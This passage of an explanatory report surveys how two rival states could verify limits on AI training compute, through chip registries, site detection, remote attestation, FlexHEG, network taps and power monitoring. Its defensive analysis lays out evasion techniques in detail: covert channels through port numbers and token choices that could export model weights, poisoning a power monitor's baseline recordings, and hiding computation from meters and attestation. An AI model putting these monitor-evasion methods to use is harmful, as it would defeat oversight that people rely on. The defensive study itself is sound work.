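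A could secretly carry out 10^26 operations in a year with about 8,000 chips. To ensure that a run of that size took at least a year, B would have to keep track of all but 0.08% of the ten million chips. Ordinary breakage, at 0.45% a year, would remove 45,000 chips, more than five times as many as A would need, so B could not simply accept A's word about which ones had failed.

Random checks would help B detect missing chips. If 0.08% of registered chips were missing, B could ask to see 3,750 chips, chosen at random by serial number, and have a 95% chance of picking at least one missing chip. About 17 of the 3,750 would have failed during the previous year, and A would have to produce their remains. But these checks cannot find chips that were never registered. To find those, B has to search for the buildings they are in.

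### Finding an undeclared site

Large clusters are hard to disguise because nearly all the electricity they use turns into heat. A cluster of 10,000 H100s, or newer chips with the same total performance, draws about 10 megawatts. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that it would fit in a building of roughly 2,000 square meters but need tall cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so one on such a small building would stand out in satellite images. Smaller clusters can use ordinary equipment:

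| Size (H100 equivalents) | Power | Visible cooling | Chance of detection from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers | Good, unless someone conceals the site |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Much lower |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-meter container | Very low |

The threshold of 10,000 comes largely from one test of an image classifier, which recognised every data center in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. An intelligence agency with better images might recognise smaller ones.

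Electricity records offer a partly independent check. A data center's demand stays high day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use less at night. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, notes that such data are less sensitive than most intelligence and so easier to share. But the records also produce false leads, because cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills run around the clock too. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, some of which can draw up to 500 megawatts. Inspectors would have to visit suspicious sites. A party could also avoid the electricity records by generating its own power.

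Concealment makes every method less reliable. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that hiding 100,000 H100 equivalents would be difficult, but that B could not rule out a deliberately hidden site of between 10,000 and 100,000. A site with 10,000 would take about nine and a half months to reach 10^26 operations. An underground site would have no visible cooling plant. Seismic sensors could detect vibrations from its machinery, but only if B already suspected the location and could put sensors nearby. A could also dampen the vibrations. Another option for A would be to build underwater. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers it unclear whether such sites could be large enough to train frontier models, and says nobody had seriously investigated how to detect them.

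Intercepting communications may not help much either, because the heaviest traffic in a training run passes between chips inside the building. If A disconnects the cluster from outside networks, there is no outside traffic to intercept.

The people involved are harder to conceal, since anyone who buys the equipment, wires the building or repairs the machines might talk. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* describes a bill that would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines collected in chip-smuggling cases. A reward paid out of fines would not work against a government that hides its own chips, because that government would not fine itself. B would have to offer protection abroad as well as money. Small sites also have fewer employees and suppliers who might come forward.

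Nuclear inspectors learned to combine such sources after missing Iraq's secret weapons program. Until the early 1990s, the International Atomic Energy Agency concentrated on inspecting particular facilities, which Avellar and Grunewald say contributed to the failure. It then began to assess a wide range of information about each state's nuclear capabilities. For chips, this would mean comparing purchase records, building permits, power use and satellite images with the registry. If A had bought cooling equipment for 150,000 chips but had declared 100,000, B would know to keep looking.

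### Small clusters and consumer hardware

A could also divide the missing chips among sites too small to stand out. A single site of 1,000 chips would need almost eight years to reach 10^26 operations, so A would have to link many sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of about 5,000 chips might jointly carry out a large run, and that inspectors may therefore need to monitor fairly small data centers. Linked sites have to exchange data over outside networks, where B has a better chance of noticing the traffic.

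Consumer hardware is even harder to register. *How to Catch a GPU* leaves gaming GPUs out of its analysis but notes that better training methods could make them useful for a violation. If a gaming card did a fifth as much work as a data center chip, A would need a million of them to match the 200,000 missing chips, even before allowing for their slower connections. That is probably impractical today, but it would become easier if the computation needed for a dangerous model fell a hundredfold.

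### Is the obstacle political or technical?

Scher and Thiergart think that governments could verify many agreements on AI soon if they had enough political will. Most of the technical methods in their report need years of development, but physical access can often replace them. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in. On this view, the main difficulty is persuading the United States and China to open their data centers and factories to each other.

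*How to Catch a GPU* is more pessimistic about the technical side. It considers tracking new chips manageable, because in the worst case governments could stop the few factories that make them. It expects the search for hidden sites to fail first as the compute needed for a violation falls. A cheating government will not show inspectors its undeclared sites, so they have to find those sites before access is of any use. The survey does not assess legal and political barriers, which it acknowledges may become a problem before the technical limits do.

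Both views can be right at different times. With today's example limit, a year-long violation takes about 8,000 chips, slightly too few for satellites to detect reliably. If better training methods halved the necessary compute each year and the parties lowered their limit to match, 1,000 chips would be enough after three years. A site that size could look like a hospital from above. The parties would then depend much more on a complete registry, which they can build only if they start recording chips before too many have disappeared.

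## Can the chips themselves report what they are doing?

B may know that a chip is in the shared facility without knowing what the chip is running. Some AI chips can report part of this through remote attestation, in which a device sends a distant party a signed statement about its identity and software. Companies already use similar methods on their own equipment. Google, for example, remotely checks that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centers, according to the think tank CNAS (2024). Google's task is easier than B's, because A has the chips in the shared facility and might want to deceive B.

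### Remote attestation step by step

Suppose A and B have both approved a program that counts the operations in each training run, and B wants to know whether one of A's chips is running it.

1. At the factory, the maker puts a secret key into the chip. It also signs a certificate stating that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip.
2. When the chip starts up, built-in code checks that the maker signed the firmware, which is the chip's lowest-level software. It then hashes the software that loads and stores the hashes, which engineers call measurements.
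3. B sends the chip a random number that it has never used before.
4. The chip signs the random number and the measurements with its secret key and sends back the result.
5. B checks the signature against the public key in the certificate, and the certificate against the maker's own public key. It then compares the measurements with the hash of the approved program.

The random number stops A from saving a good reply and sending it again next week. The secret key stops a different machine from answering. If A had altered the program, its hash would no longer match.

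An AI job usually runs on a CPU (a server's general-purpose processor) as well as on GPUs, so B needs reports from both. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this works on Blackwell, the generation of Nvidia chips that followed the H100. The verifier receives one signed report on the protected part of the CPU and another on the GPU. The GPU releases the session keys only after both reports pass, so B can wait for a valid result before sending any data.

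A valid reply shows that a genuine chip loaded a particular piece of software, but not that the software is harmless. To check that, B has to read the source code and confirm that it produces the approved hash. Even then, if the approved software is a general toolkit for AI work, A could use it to train almost anything without changing the measurements, because they cover only what the chip loaded at launch. The approved program would have to keep its own record of the models and data that arrived later.

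Each reply also covers only the chips that took part. If 95,000 of the facility's 100,000 chips sent perfect replies, B would still know nothing about the other 5,000, which might be idle or training a secret model.

A could also cheat between checks by running a secret job overnight, then restarting the chips with the approved program in time to pass B's check in the morning. Hourly checks on every chip would produce 2.4 million short replies a day, which computers could easily handle, but A could still run secret jobs between checks. B needs a count of operations that survives a restart and that A cannot alter. The H100 has counters that track operations, but Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that engineers designed them for debugging and that firmware can access them.

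### What Nvidia's current chips support

Nvidia's attestation is part of a wider feature, confidential computing, which protects data while a chip is processing it. Confidential computing relies on a trusted execution environment, an area that shields code and data from the rest of the machine, including the owner's operating system. Cloud companies offer it to customers who want to process private data on rented computers. B similarly needs to keep its weights and training data from A's staff.

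The H100 already had keys fused into it at manufacture, checked its firmware at start-up, and produced signed reports. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), it encrypted data travelling between the CPU and the GPU but left the GPU's memory and the direct links between GPUs unprotected. Several H100s working together had to send their protected data through the host computer, which was slower.

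Blackwell chips can encrypt the direct links between GPUs. Yin and Wang (2026), who work at the confidential-computing firm Phala, tested this in *The Serialized Bridge* on a server with eight B300s, a Blackwell model. Customers can use protected groups of one, two, four or eight GPUs. In a group of two, the GPUs exchanged data at 510 gigabytes per second. A group of four started correctly, but Yin and Wang did not run a job on it, and a software fault prevented a full test of eight. Sources differ on whether Blackwell also encrypts GPU memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* predicted that it would, while Yin and Wang describe a barrier that controls access to unencrypted memory.

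They also found an important gap. Switches carry data between the GPUs, and software on the host's side sets the routes. The customer can check its own GPUs but cannot verify the routes or the software that sets them. In the example, B would have to trust A with both.

Confidential mode barely slows calculations. On a standard test, the B300 ran at 99.8% of its normal speed. But data moved much more slowly between the CPU and GPU, so the server answered users' requests 13% to 27% more slowly. Changing one software setting recovered 57% of the loss in one set of tests. If the agreement measured B's share only in chip-hours, B would bear this loss on its own jobs.

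Nvidia's newest system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, extends the protection to a whole rack. VentureBeat reports that it encrypts every link among 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. Eleven cloud providers, including Microsoft Azure, are adopting the technology, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch*.

A training run on 20,000 chips would occupy 278 of these racks. B could collect a report from each one, but it would also need evidence that they were all working on the declared run and that no other racks were helping. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, calls today's coverage a patchwork and proposes extending it to an entire data center.

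Confidential computing can also work against verification, because it hides forbidden jobs as well as permitted ones. To enforce the training limit, both parties would have to jointly approve software that reports the number of operations, and run it inside the protected areas.

### How close each mechanism is to use

Ansari reviewed 20 proposed mechanisms for governing compute and rated how close each is to practical use. "Currently deployable" mechanisms have working systems or prototypes, "near-term" ones need engineering but no fundamental research, those that "require R&D" are plausible but lack a working prototype, and "speculative" ones are only concepts. Some mechanisms appear more than once below because Ansari rated an easier and a harder version separately.

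| Rating | Monitoring | Verification | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Cloud billing records; recognising AI workloads when operators cooperate; rough power monitoring; trade data analysis | Physical inspection | Refusing cloud access; export controls; compute licences based on reporting; monitoring chip factories and restricting their equipment |
| Near-term | Recognising AI workloads despite evasion; power monitoring specific to AI; customer identity checks; location tracking by software; chip registries | Remote attestation built on commercial products | Limits on outside networking equipment; comprehensive controls on chip production |
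| Requires R&D | Operation counting on the chip; tamper-resistant location tracking | Attestation of workloads; proof of training; FlexHEG; remote attestation that can withstand a state | Off-switches in chips; remote disablement; licences that chips enforce |
| Speculative | None | Training runs that need several parties' cryptographic approval | Networking limits built into chips; politically acceptable remote disablement |

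Nearly all mechanisms that could show B what a chip computed still require R&D. B can use existing mechanisms to learn roughly how much compute A is using and who has access to it, but these often rely on A's cooperation.

In April 2026, Ansari gave workload attestation a low rating, partly because confidential computing did not yet support several GPUs at once. Yin and Wang's tests the following month showed that it could. But they tested far fewer chips than a cluster of thousands would have.

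Ansari compares three ways to count operations on a chip. Adapting the chip's existing counters would be cheapest and might be enough for a regulator dealing with cooperative companies, but it would also be the easiest to defeat. The second option would scatter 10,000 security blocks across the chip, each allowing a certain amount of computation before it needed new authorization. At 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would take up 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion transistors, though Ansari doubts that 40,000 is enough for a block that includes defenses against physical attack. The third option puts the counting in a separate processor, where designers can concentrate those defenses.

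### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

That separate processor is the central idea of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG. The original concept came from David Dalrymple, a researcher at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, and Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, turned it into a fuller design with three main elements:

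- A guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world. It can see the data and instructions that go in and out, as well as some of what happens inside the AI chip, and it can encrypt and sign data.
- A tamper-resistant enclosure surrounds both chips and their memory. If someone tries to break in, it erases the secret keys and can also disable the AI chip permanently.
- The guarantee processor checks the agreed rules locally, so the confidential details of a job do not have to leave the device.

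Suppose A trains a model on 20,000 such chips. Each guarantee processor counts the operations on its own chip, and the processors exchange signed totals. They then produce a single statement for B that the run used fewer than 10^26 operations. B does not learn the exact number or anything about the model.

The design might also handle a run that A stops and later resumes. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that the processors could encrypt a model's weights before they leave a device, so that only approved devices could use them. If the processors also attached the number of operations so far to the weights, the count for a resumed run would continue from that number instead of restarting at zero.

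Besides reporting, the processors could also enforce rules. In the example, they might halt a run at 10^26 operations unless A and B had both signed a permission. A time-limited permission requires a clock that A cannot turn back, and *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists such a clock among the design's requirements. Petrie and colleagues also suggest that chips should stop working if they go too long without an update, perhaps three months, and that several parties should have to sign each update. To protect owners from ever stricter rules, a chip could always return to a permanent basic version, which might limit only the size of a cluster.

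Advocates of the new hardware argue that software alone is too easy to tamper with. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* adds that purely cryptographic proofs still require an extremely large amount of computation for AI workloads. But even a perfect guarantee processor could check only the computation, and a model that searches a computer system for weaknesses performs the same computation whether the user wants to repair them or exploit them.

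FlexHEG is still mostly a design. In 2024, a team was building a demonstration device from ordinary components for less than $5,000, without trying to meet all the security requirements. Some of the parts are further along. OpenTitan, an open-source security chip that could serve as a basis for the guarantee processor, already has users. lowRISC's *OpenTitan Earl Grey 2 to support CHERI and PQC* describes the next version. At the BSides Las Vegas security conference in 2025, researchers presented tests of a system that destroys a GPU when someone tampers with it. An early version of FlexHEG might use the network card already in each server as the guarantee processor and rely on locks, seals and cameras for physical protection.

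Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop this kind of hardware, and that it would take another four years to become widespread. If the companies started now, it would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Older chips could still be used to cheat both before and after that, so the parties would have to retire them or monitor them in some other way.

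### Who could falsify a report?

The maker, its government and whoever has the chip could each make a false report look genuine. The maker could certify a key that is not inside a chip, and an ordinary computer with that key could then send valid replies. The maker could also sign firmware that reports false measurements. Its government could secretly order it to do either. Whoever has the chip can try to extract its key in a laboratory.

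Suppose the parties are the United States and China, and they use Nvidia chips. If the facility is in the United States, all three of these powers are on the American side, and China has little reason to believe the reports. If the facility is in China, the United States may trust the maker but has to worry about what Chinese engineers could do to the chips. China might suspect that the chips contain a hidden way for the United States to spy on it or shut the facility down.

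Nvidia runs an online service that checks its chips' reports, and dotmagazine (2026) describes this as a third-party audit. That description is fair for a company renting chips from a cloud provider, but China would have to rely on an American company to check its own product.

Researchers with physical access have already broken trusted execution environments from Nvidia, AMD and Intel, according to Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025). In at least two cases, this let untrusted users present attestations that blockchain services accepted. Unmitigated Risk's *Confidential Computing's Inconvenient Truth* (April 2026) observed that the list of known vulnerabilities in confidential computing was growing every year.

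Makers generally don't intend these products to resist sophisticated physical attacks. This is reasonable if the customer fears a hacker or a curious administrator and trusts the cloud company to guard its building. The products are much less helpful to B, because A owns the building.

Ansari argues that the hardware does not have to be unbreakable. Commercial cheats will give up if breaking it costs more than complying. A state could break into individual chips, but breaking into thousands would be slow and expensive, and the aim should be to ensure that tampering leaves evidence. If every chip has its own key and B keeps track of them all, A would have to extract 5,000 keys to fake the replies of 5,000 chips. B's inspectors could then take chips away at random and examine them. As with false records, a few dozen would probably include at least one altered chip.

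Inspecting a sample of chips works only if the inspectors can recognise an altered one. They may not be able to if the chip was altered during design or manufacture. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) notes that malicious changes to hardware most plausibly enter at those stages, and that engineers can design them to stay dormant during ordinary tests. One such change could affect every chip in a production run, and taking a larger sample would not help inspectors who could not recognise it.

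### Can rivals trust the same chip?

Some researchers conclude that rival states will never accept evidence from each other's complex chips. A modern AI chip has tens of billions of transistors, and showing that none of them does anything harmful is far harder than showing that the chip works. Nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for about three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with very simple devices. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* cites an April 2026 Oxford study of ways to verify chips during design and manufacture, which found that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. A flaw built into the hardware may also be impossible to repair once the chips are in use.

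The secrecy of commercial designs makes this worse. Outside researchers had to work out for themselves much of how Nvidia's confidential computing works, as *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes. A foreign government would want to know much more before relying on the technology.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, are more optimistic. They accept that existing commercial designs would probably not be secure enough, but they argue that the guarantee processor can be much simpler than the AI chip and that its design can be public. Experts from both sides could then examine the design and demand a reason for every choice. Their review might still miss a subtle weakness. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards.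 If that risk worried the parties too much, they could design the processor together from the start.

The two sides could also each supply a processor. Both processors would follow the same specification and check the same job, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. For example, it would lock if A's processor falsely reported 9 × 10^25 operations and B's reported 1.1 × 10^26. The two sides could also build nested enclosures, so that an intruder would have to defeat both. Aarne and Petrie suggest that duplication might raise the cost of the security hardware from about 5% of the chip's cost to 10%, which they think the parties could tolerate.

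Two processors would make cheating harder but a shutdown easier to cause, since either side could lock the device by making its own processor give a wrong answer. B would also need a way to check that A had manufactured its processor to match the public design, although a deliberate flaw would matter less with B's own processor alongside it.

A more serious problem is that both processors would be monitoring the same AI chip. They can measure what goes in and out, but they depend on the chip for some information about what happens inside. If its maker had built it to underreport its operations, two honest processors could report the same false total. To catch this, B would have to repeat some of the work on hardware it trusts, or compare the reported total with evidence from outside the chip.

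## Can equipment outside the chips record what a data center ran?

The parties can attach power sensors to a data center's cables, along with network taps, which copy traffic. These devices don't rely on what an AI chip reports about itself, so they could help expose a chip built to underreport its activity. The parties can also add them to existing sites without waiting for new chips.

Other industries already use taps to watch people who may have something to hide. The German stock exchange has 60 devices that copy and timestamp trading traffic, and about 100 American telecom providers use one company's equipment for lawful wiretaps. But a single authority oversees each of those systems, whereas A and B would each suspect the other's devices.

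### One request in the low-trust design

Cankaya's 2026 working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes a monitoring system for two rival states. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. In this design, the chips sit in sealed units, perhaps a few hundred to a unit for inference, and every link between a unit and the outside passes through a tap.

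1. The question enters the unit over an optical fiber. A passive splitter copies the light to the tap. The answer leaves over the same link, and the tap receives a copy of that too, mixed with file transfers, administrators' commands and other customers' traffic.
2. The tap cuts this stream into groups of packets, the small parcels in which networks send data, and hashes each group. It does not interpret the contents or separate one answer from the next.
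3. The hashes leave over another fiber, which a splitter divides so that A and B receive the same ones. Each party notes when they arrive. The tap does not send the time itself, because someone could hide a message in the last digits.
4. A hashes its own copy of the traffic and checks that the results match.
5. A keeps the traffic, or enough information to reproduce it, and writes a manifest stating which hashes belong to which job.

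A could lie in the manifest, but the hashes commit A to the actual traffic. If B later challenges the hashes that cover this answer, A has to load the matching records onto isolated computers at the facility, which check the records without showing them to B. B can also run new checks on old records, so A would have to guess which forms of cheating future software will detect.

All this depends on A having no other way to communicate with the chips. The parties would have to guard the building, watch the cabling, and use sensors to look for hidden radio or sound signals.

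### Why a splitter is easier to trust than a processor

The simplest kind of splitter is two glass fibers with their cores fused together, so that some of the light crosses from one to the other. It has no circuits or software. Inspectors from both sides can examine it under a microscope, or swap in a spare and take the original to a laboratory. A one-way link can be almost as simple. Only the sending end has a laser and only the receiving end has a light detector, so the receiving end can't send anything back. A can add splitters to check that no light comes back.

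Processors are much harder to inspect. Researchers have shown that someone can sabotage a chip during manufacture by changing the pattern of impurities in its silicon, without adding or moving any circuits. Even an electron microscope probably would not reveal the change. The MIRI design therefore compares the outputs of the parties' own processors, like the paired processors proposed for FlexHEG.

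Suppose B supplies the tap and trusts it to hash the traffic correctly, but A fears that it will secretly send out customers' data. A's device hashes the same traffic, and the splitter on the outgoing fiber gives A a copy of every bit the tap sends. If the tap adds anything to the hashes, its output will differ from that of A's device.

B's tap could still hide a message in the timing of the light pulses or in tiny changes to the light itself. To remove these signals, A passes the hashes through a forwarding device that converts the light to electricity and back, and sends the hashes on in batches or at random times. But A's forwarder could then alter the hashes. Another splitter lets B detect this by returning a copy of the forwarder's output to B's tap, which compares it with the hashes it sent.

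Each party now has to trust only its own processor and some glass it can inspect. B could still leak about one bit per failure by programming its device to fail at chosen moments, so the parties would have to agree on how many failures to tolerate before they investigate.

### A gateway for the whole site

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* applies these ideas to all traffic between a data center and the outside world. It proposes a gateway that would hash the contents of this traffic and remove hidden messages from the packets' address labels. The gateway should stop A from getting a large result, such as a trained model, out of the building unnoticed, though it would not directly stop A from running a secret job.

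Even a harmless-looking label can carry a message. For example, the computer that opens an internet connection can choose the connection's port number. Someone who used port 5000 for a zero and 5001 for a one could send about 10 megabytes a day by opening 1,000 connections a second. The gateway would replace these port numbers with random ones. To stop either party from controlling the random numbers, each would commit to a number, both would then reveal their numbers, and the gateway would combine them. It would also hold packets briefly and release them on a fixed schedule.

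The paper estimates the data rate for 100,000 GPUs, the size of the example facility, with all of them answering users. It assumes that each GPU generates 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, and that each token travels in a 200-byte wrapper. The site then sends

100,000 × 2,000 × 200 = 4 × 10^10 bytes, or 40 gigabytes, per second.

A would have to store about 1.26 million terabytes a year, on hard drives costing about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data center. B would need another 200,000 terabytes for the hashes if the gateway hashed every token separately. Both storage figures are upper limits, and sending and hashing tokens in groups would greatly reduce them.

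Grouping also makes it harder for B to guess what A hashed. A model typically has about 200,000 possible tokens, so B could easily identify a token that was hashed alone. The paper estimates that one specialised chip could recover any meaningful phrase of fewer than seven tokens within a month. It suggests putting at least ten tokens in each wrapper, or hashing many packets together.

The taps themselves would be cheap. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, a research note by Cankaya updated in April 2026, estimates that the hardware at the edge of a site with 200,000 GPUs would cost $885,000, with capacity for 100 times the traffic that answering users would produce. That is about 0.01% of the $9.3 billion cost of Colossus 1, a data center that xAI built.

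The gateway is still only a design. In simulation, it handled about 39 megabits a second, roughly 8,000 times too slow for the 40 gigabytes a second above. Speed may not be the main difficulty, because an earlier group built a device that removed hidden messages at 100 gigabits a second. However, that group assumed that everyone trusted whoever ran the device.

The largest remaining leak is in the model's answers. A model usually chooses each token partly at random, and small rounding differences can prevent an exact match when B's side repeats the calculation. If B tolerates these differences, A can hide information in the choice of tokens, at an estimated 0.1 bits per token. With every chip in the example facility answering users, and A controlling all the answers, this comes to

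2 × 10^8 × 0.1 = 2 × 10^7 bits per second,

which would export a two-terabyte model in about nine days. The remedy is to make the calculations exactly repeatable. In April 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek published software that does this for a frontier model, apparently with little loss of speed.

### Work that sends little across the tapped link

Taps at the edge work best for inference for outside customers, because every answer has to leave the building. A training run can go a month without sending anything out. A could then use the finished model on site and export only a few sentences of results. The gateway's designers think completely blocking such short messages is probably futile, so B would need other evidence to find the secret computation.

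Taps inside the building would record some of what a data center ran. Cankaya's research note estimates that tapping the storage network, where chips load datasets and save weights, would cost 0.3% to 0.5% as much as the data center. The links between chips carry too much data to store, so taps there could record only random samples, and would cost about 0.2% to 1.5% as much as the data center.

Some links are very hard to tap. Chips in the same rack often exchange data over copper wires, and a glass splitter cannot copy signals from copper. A copper tap would need new hardware, which would take at least a year to develop before manufacturing could start, and probably the cooperation of networking equipment makers. Nvidia already joins 72 GPUs with copper and plans larger groups. Google's pods can contain more than 9,000 chips, enough for the secret run on 5,000 chips. Cankaya warns that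 an entire frontier training run could finish inside one pod without its data crossing a tap between pods.

Encryption can also make a recording useless. If a trusted execution environment never releases its keys, A cannot decrypt the recorded traffic for a check, even if A wants to.

B could instead test whether a machine has room for a secret job. In a memory challenge, B fills the machine's memory with random data and then asks for pieces of it without warning. A fast, correct reply suggests the data is still there, leaving no space for a model. According to Cankaya, a machine can read its own memory in about 0.1 microseconds, but fetching the data from another server takes one or two microseconds. Nobody has yet shown that a probe on the network can detect this difference. Filling the memory of a whole pod would also interrupt its work for tens of minutes.

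Another option is to restrict the links between chips instead of recording their traffic. Training a large model requires much more communication between chips than running it does. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments in which limits on these links affected training and inference differently. Such limits could suit a site that had promised to do only inference, but not the example facility, where both parties want to train models.

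A run that spans several sites has to send data between them, but to measure the whole run, B would need taps at every site and a way to add up the parts. Otherwise, one large run could be declared as three separate runs of 5 × 10^25 operations, one at each site. If one of the sites were undeclared, B would have a record of data leaving the declared sites but not of what happened to it at the undeclared one.

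### Recognising training by its power use

A secret job uses electricity even if it sends nothing over the network. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested whether the current drawn by one H200 NVL, an Nvidia data-center GPU, could reveal training. A coil clamped around the GPU's power cables measured the current about 200,000 times a second. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of work with a small language model of 168 million weights.

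The declared work was reading prompts, generating answers and sitting idle. Kimpson's software learned what the current looked like during this work and flagged any five-second stretch that looked different. It received no examples of training runs.

Kimpson then disguised training in five ways, including alternating it with inference, running both at once, and varying the timing of its steps. The software flagged at least 99.9% of the stretches that contained training. To test the software as a continuous monitor, Kimpson hid bursts of training lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes inside work declared as serving. The software detected all 188 bursts that counted towards the result, although an alarm was already on when 47 of them started. For the other 141, the median delay before detection was three seconds.

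The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for most of that time. It generated answers for only 28 minutes, without a false alarm, which is too short a test to rule out a rate of about six an hour. Even one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean about 11,000 an hour across 100,000 chips. B could investigate only when many chips triggered alarms together, as they would in a large training run, but Kimpson did not test several chips at once.

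A bigger weakness is that A could spoil the recordings the software learns from. In one test, Kimpson added 18 stretches of training to the 340 that set the alarm threshold. The monitor then completely missed one kind of hidden training, where training and inference ran side by side at full speed. It still caught undisguised training, so B could not have found the problem by running an ordinary training job as a test. B would have to watch A's machines while making the recordings. Recording over several days would be preferable, since in a smaller check, a monitor that had learned from about four minutes of one day's serving flagged 29% of the serving on other days.

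Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, also measured the current of one H200, but they trained their software on labelled examples of training, inference and non-AI work. They used 17 models with 4 to 21 billion weights. The software correctly classified 97% of recordings from models that were not in its training examples.

They then tested four disguises, each time without showing the software that disguise in advance. It caught three at least 99% of the time, but it caught the fourth, which mixes inference with brief updates to a small set of extra weights, only 48% to 88% of the time. A special rule that detects the dip in power during an update raised this to at least 98%. The disguises reduced the operator's training speed by 28% to 69%, depending on the disguise and the model.

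Kimpson did not try that fourth disguise, so the results do not show which method is better. But they suggest that a classifier trained on one set of jobs may fail on another. When Kimpson applied Gargiulo and Kulp's two published classifiers to the new recordings, one labelled all the declared prompt reading as training, and the other missed the training that ran alongside inference.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses readings from the chip's own sensors instead of a probe. But A controls the software that reports those readings and could invent them or replay old ones.

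### One meter for the whole building

Fitting a probe to each of 100,000 chips would be a large job. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) considers using a single power meter instead. Changes in a site's power use might show that it is doing AI work, although *How to Catch a GPU* points out that the amount of power it uses does not. During training, the chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so their power use rises and falls together.

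In simulations, a meter that took at least two readings a second detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The best disguise was to vary the amount of work between exchanges. This hid training in up to 73% of five-minute recordings, but a day of monitoring still caught at least 87% of the runs. The disguise also increased the compute needed to get an equally good model, by 93% to 267% in small experiments. If the same were true at the example facility, the 29-day run would take between 56 and 106 days.

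These simulations don't show whether B would notice a small diversion. The training run accounted for 90% of the peak power of the simulated site's AI work, while the secret run on 5,000 chips would use about 5% of the example facility. Other machines with a regular one-second cycle could also trigger the alarm.

A meter is less useful for measuring how much computation took place. The energy that each operation needs depends on the number format and even on the numbers themselves, since multiplying zeros takes less energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured this on Nvidia's A100, an older data-center GPU. A 16-bit operation took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). A could run its declared work with cheap numbers, let B assume that they were expensive ones, and spend the difference on hidden work. A hidden 8-bit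 operation might take only 0.51 picojoules, so each declared operation could provide cover for about

(2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 ≈ 2 hidden operations.

The chip also needs time to perform the hidden operations. In the worst case, the declared work takes up 42% of the chip's capacity, leaving 58% of its time for hidden work. Because the A100 can perform 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, the hidden work could equal 116% of the chip's full 16-bit capacity, more than twice the declared work. A might not be able to reach this upper limit, but the researchers constructed a schedule that hid at least 41%.

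B can lower the limit by having the declared work run again under the same conditions and measuring the energy it uses. Combined with the tightest other restrictions that Kimpson and colleagues considered, this lowers the limit to 5.9% of capacity. If that figure applied to the example facility, A could still hide 10^26 operations in about six and a half months.

Power measurements could also reveal A's secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cite experiments in which attackers used physical signals from chips to recover the structure of AI models and their weights. A would probably want to keep the recordings on site and send only the alarms to B. The MIRI design already does this with its radio and sound sensors.

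### Tests at data-center scale

No one has published a test of any of these systems across a whole AI data center. The experiments with real power measurements each used a single GPU, and the study of a whole site used simulated data. The hardware engineering firm Amodo says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that it is building a pilot of network taps on one rack of H200s, which will also repeat some of the calculations. The same article, from mid-2026, describes a test by Lucid Computing, a startup with racks of H100 servers in a research cluster. A government-funded team of attackers controls the test plan and publishes both failures and successes.

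A larger trial would settle some questions that a one-rack trial cannot. Cankaya's cost estimates depend on the volume and content of the traffic entering and leaving an AI data center, which outsiders do not know in detail. It is also uncertain whether the fastest optical links would still work reliably after a splitter takes some of their light.

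## How can a workload be checked without revealing the model?

Network taps give B hashes of the traffic that went into and out of A's machines. To find out whether A described the work truthfully, somebody has to test the recorded data against A's declaration. If B had the model, it could rerun the same question and compare the answers. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that this check needs the weights, the full input and the random numbers used to choose each word, and that A will not hand those over.

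Researchers have proposed two ways to check a workload without revealing the model. A can bring the data into a sealed room, where computers repeat the work and release only a verdict. Or A can keep the data and give B a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a statement is true and reveals nothing else.

### Recomputation in a sealed room

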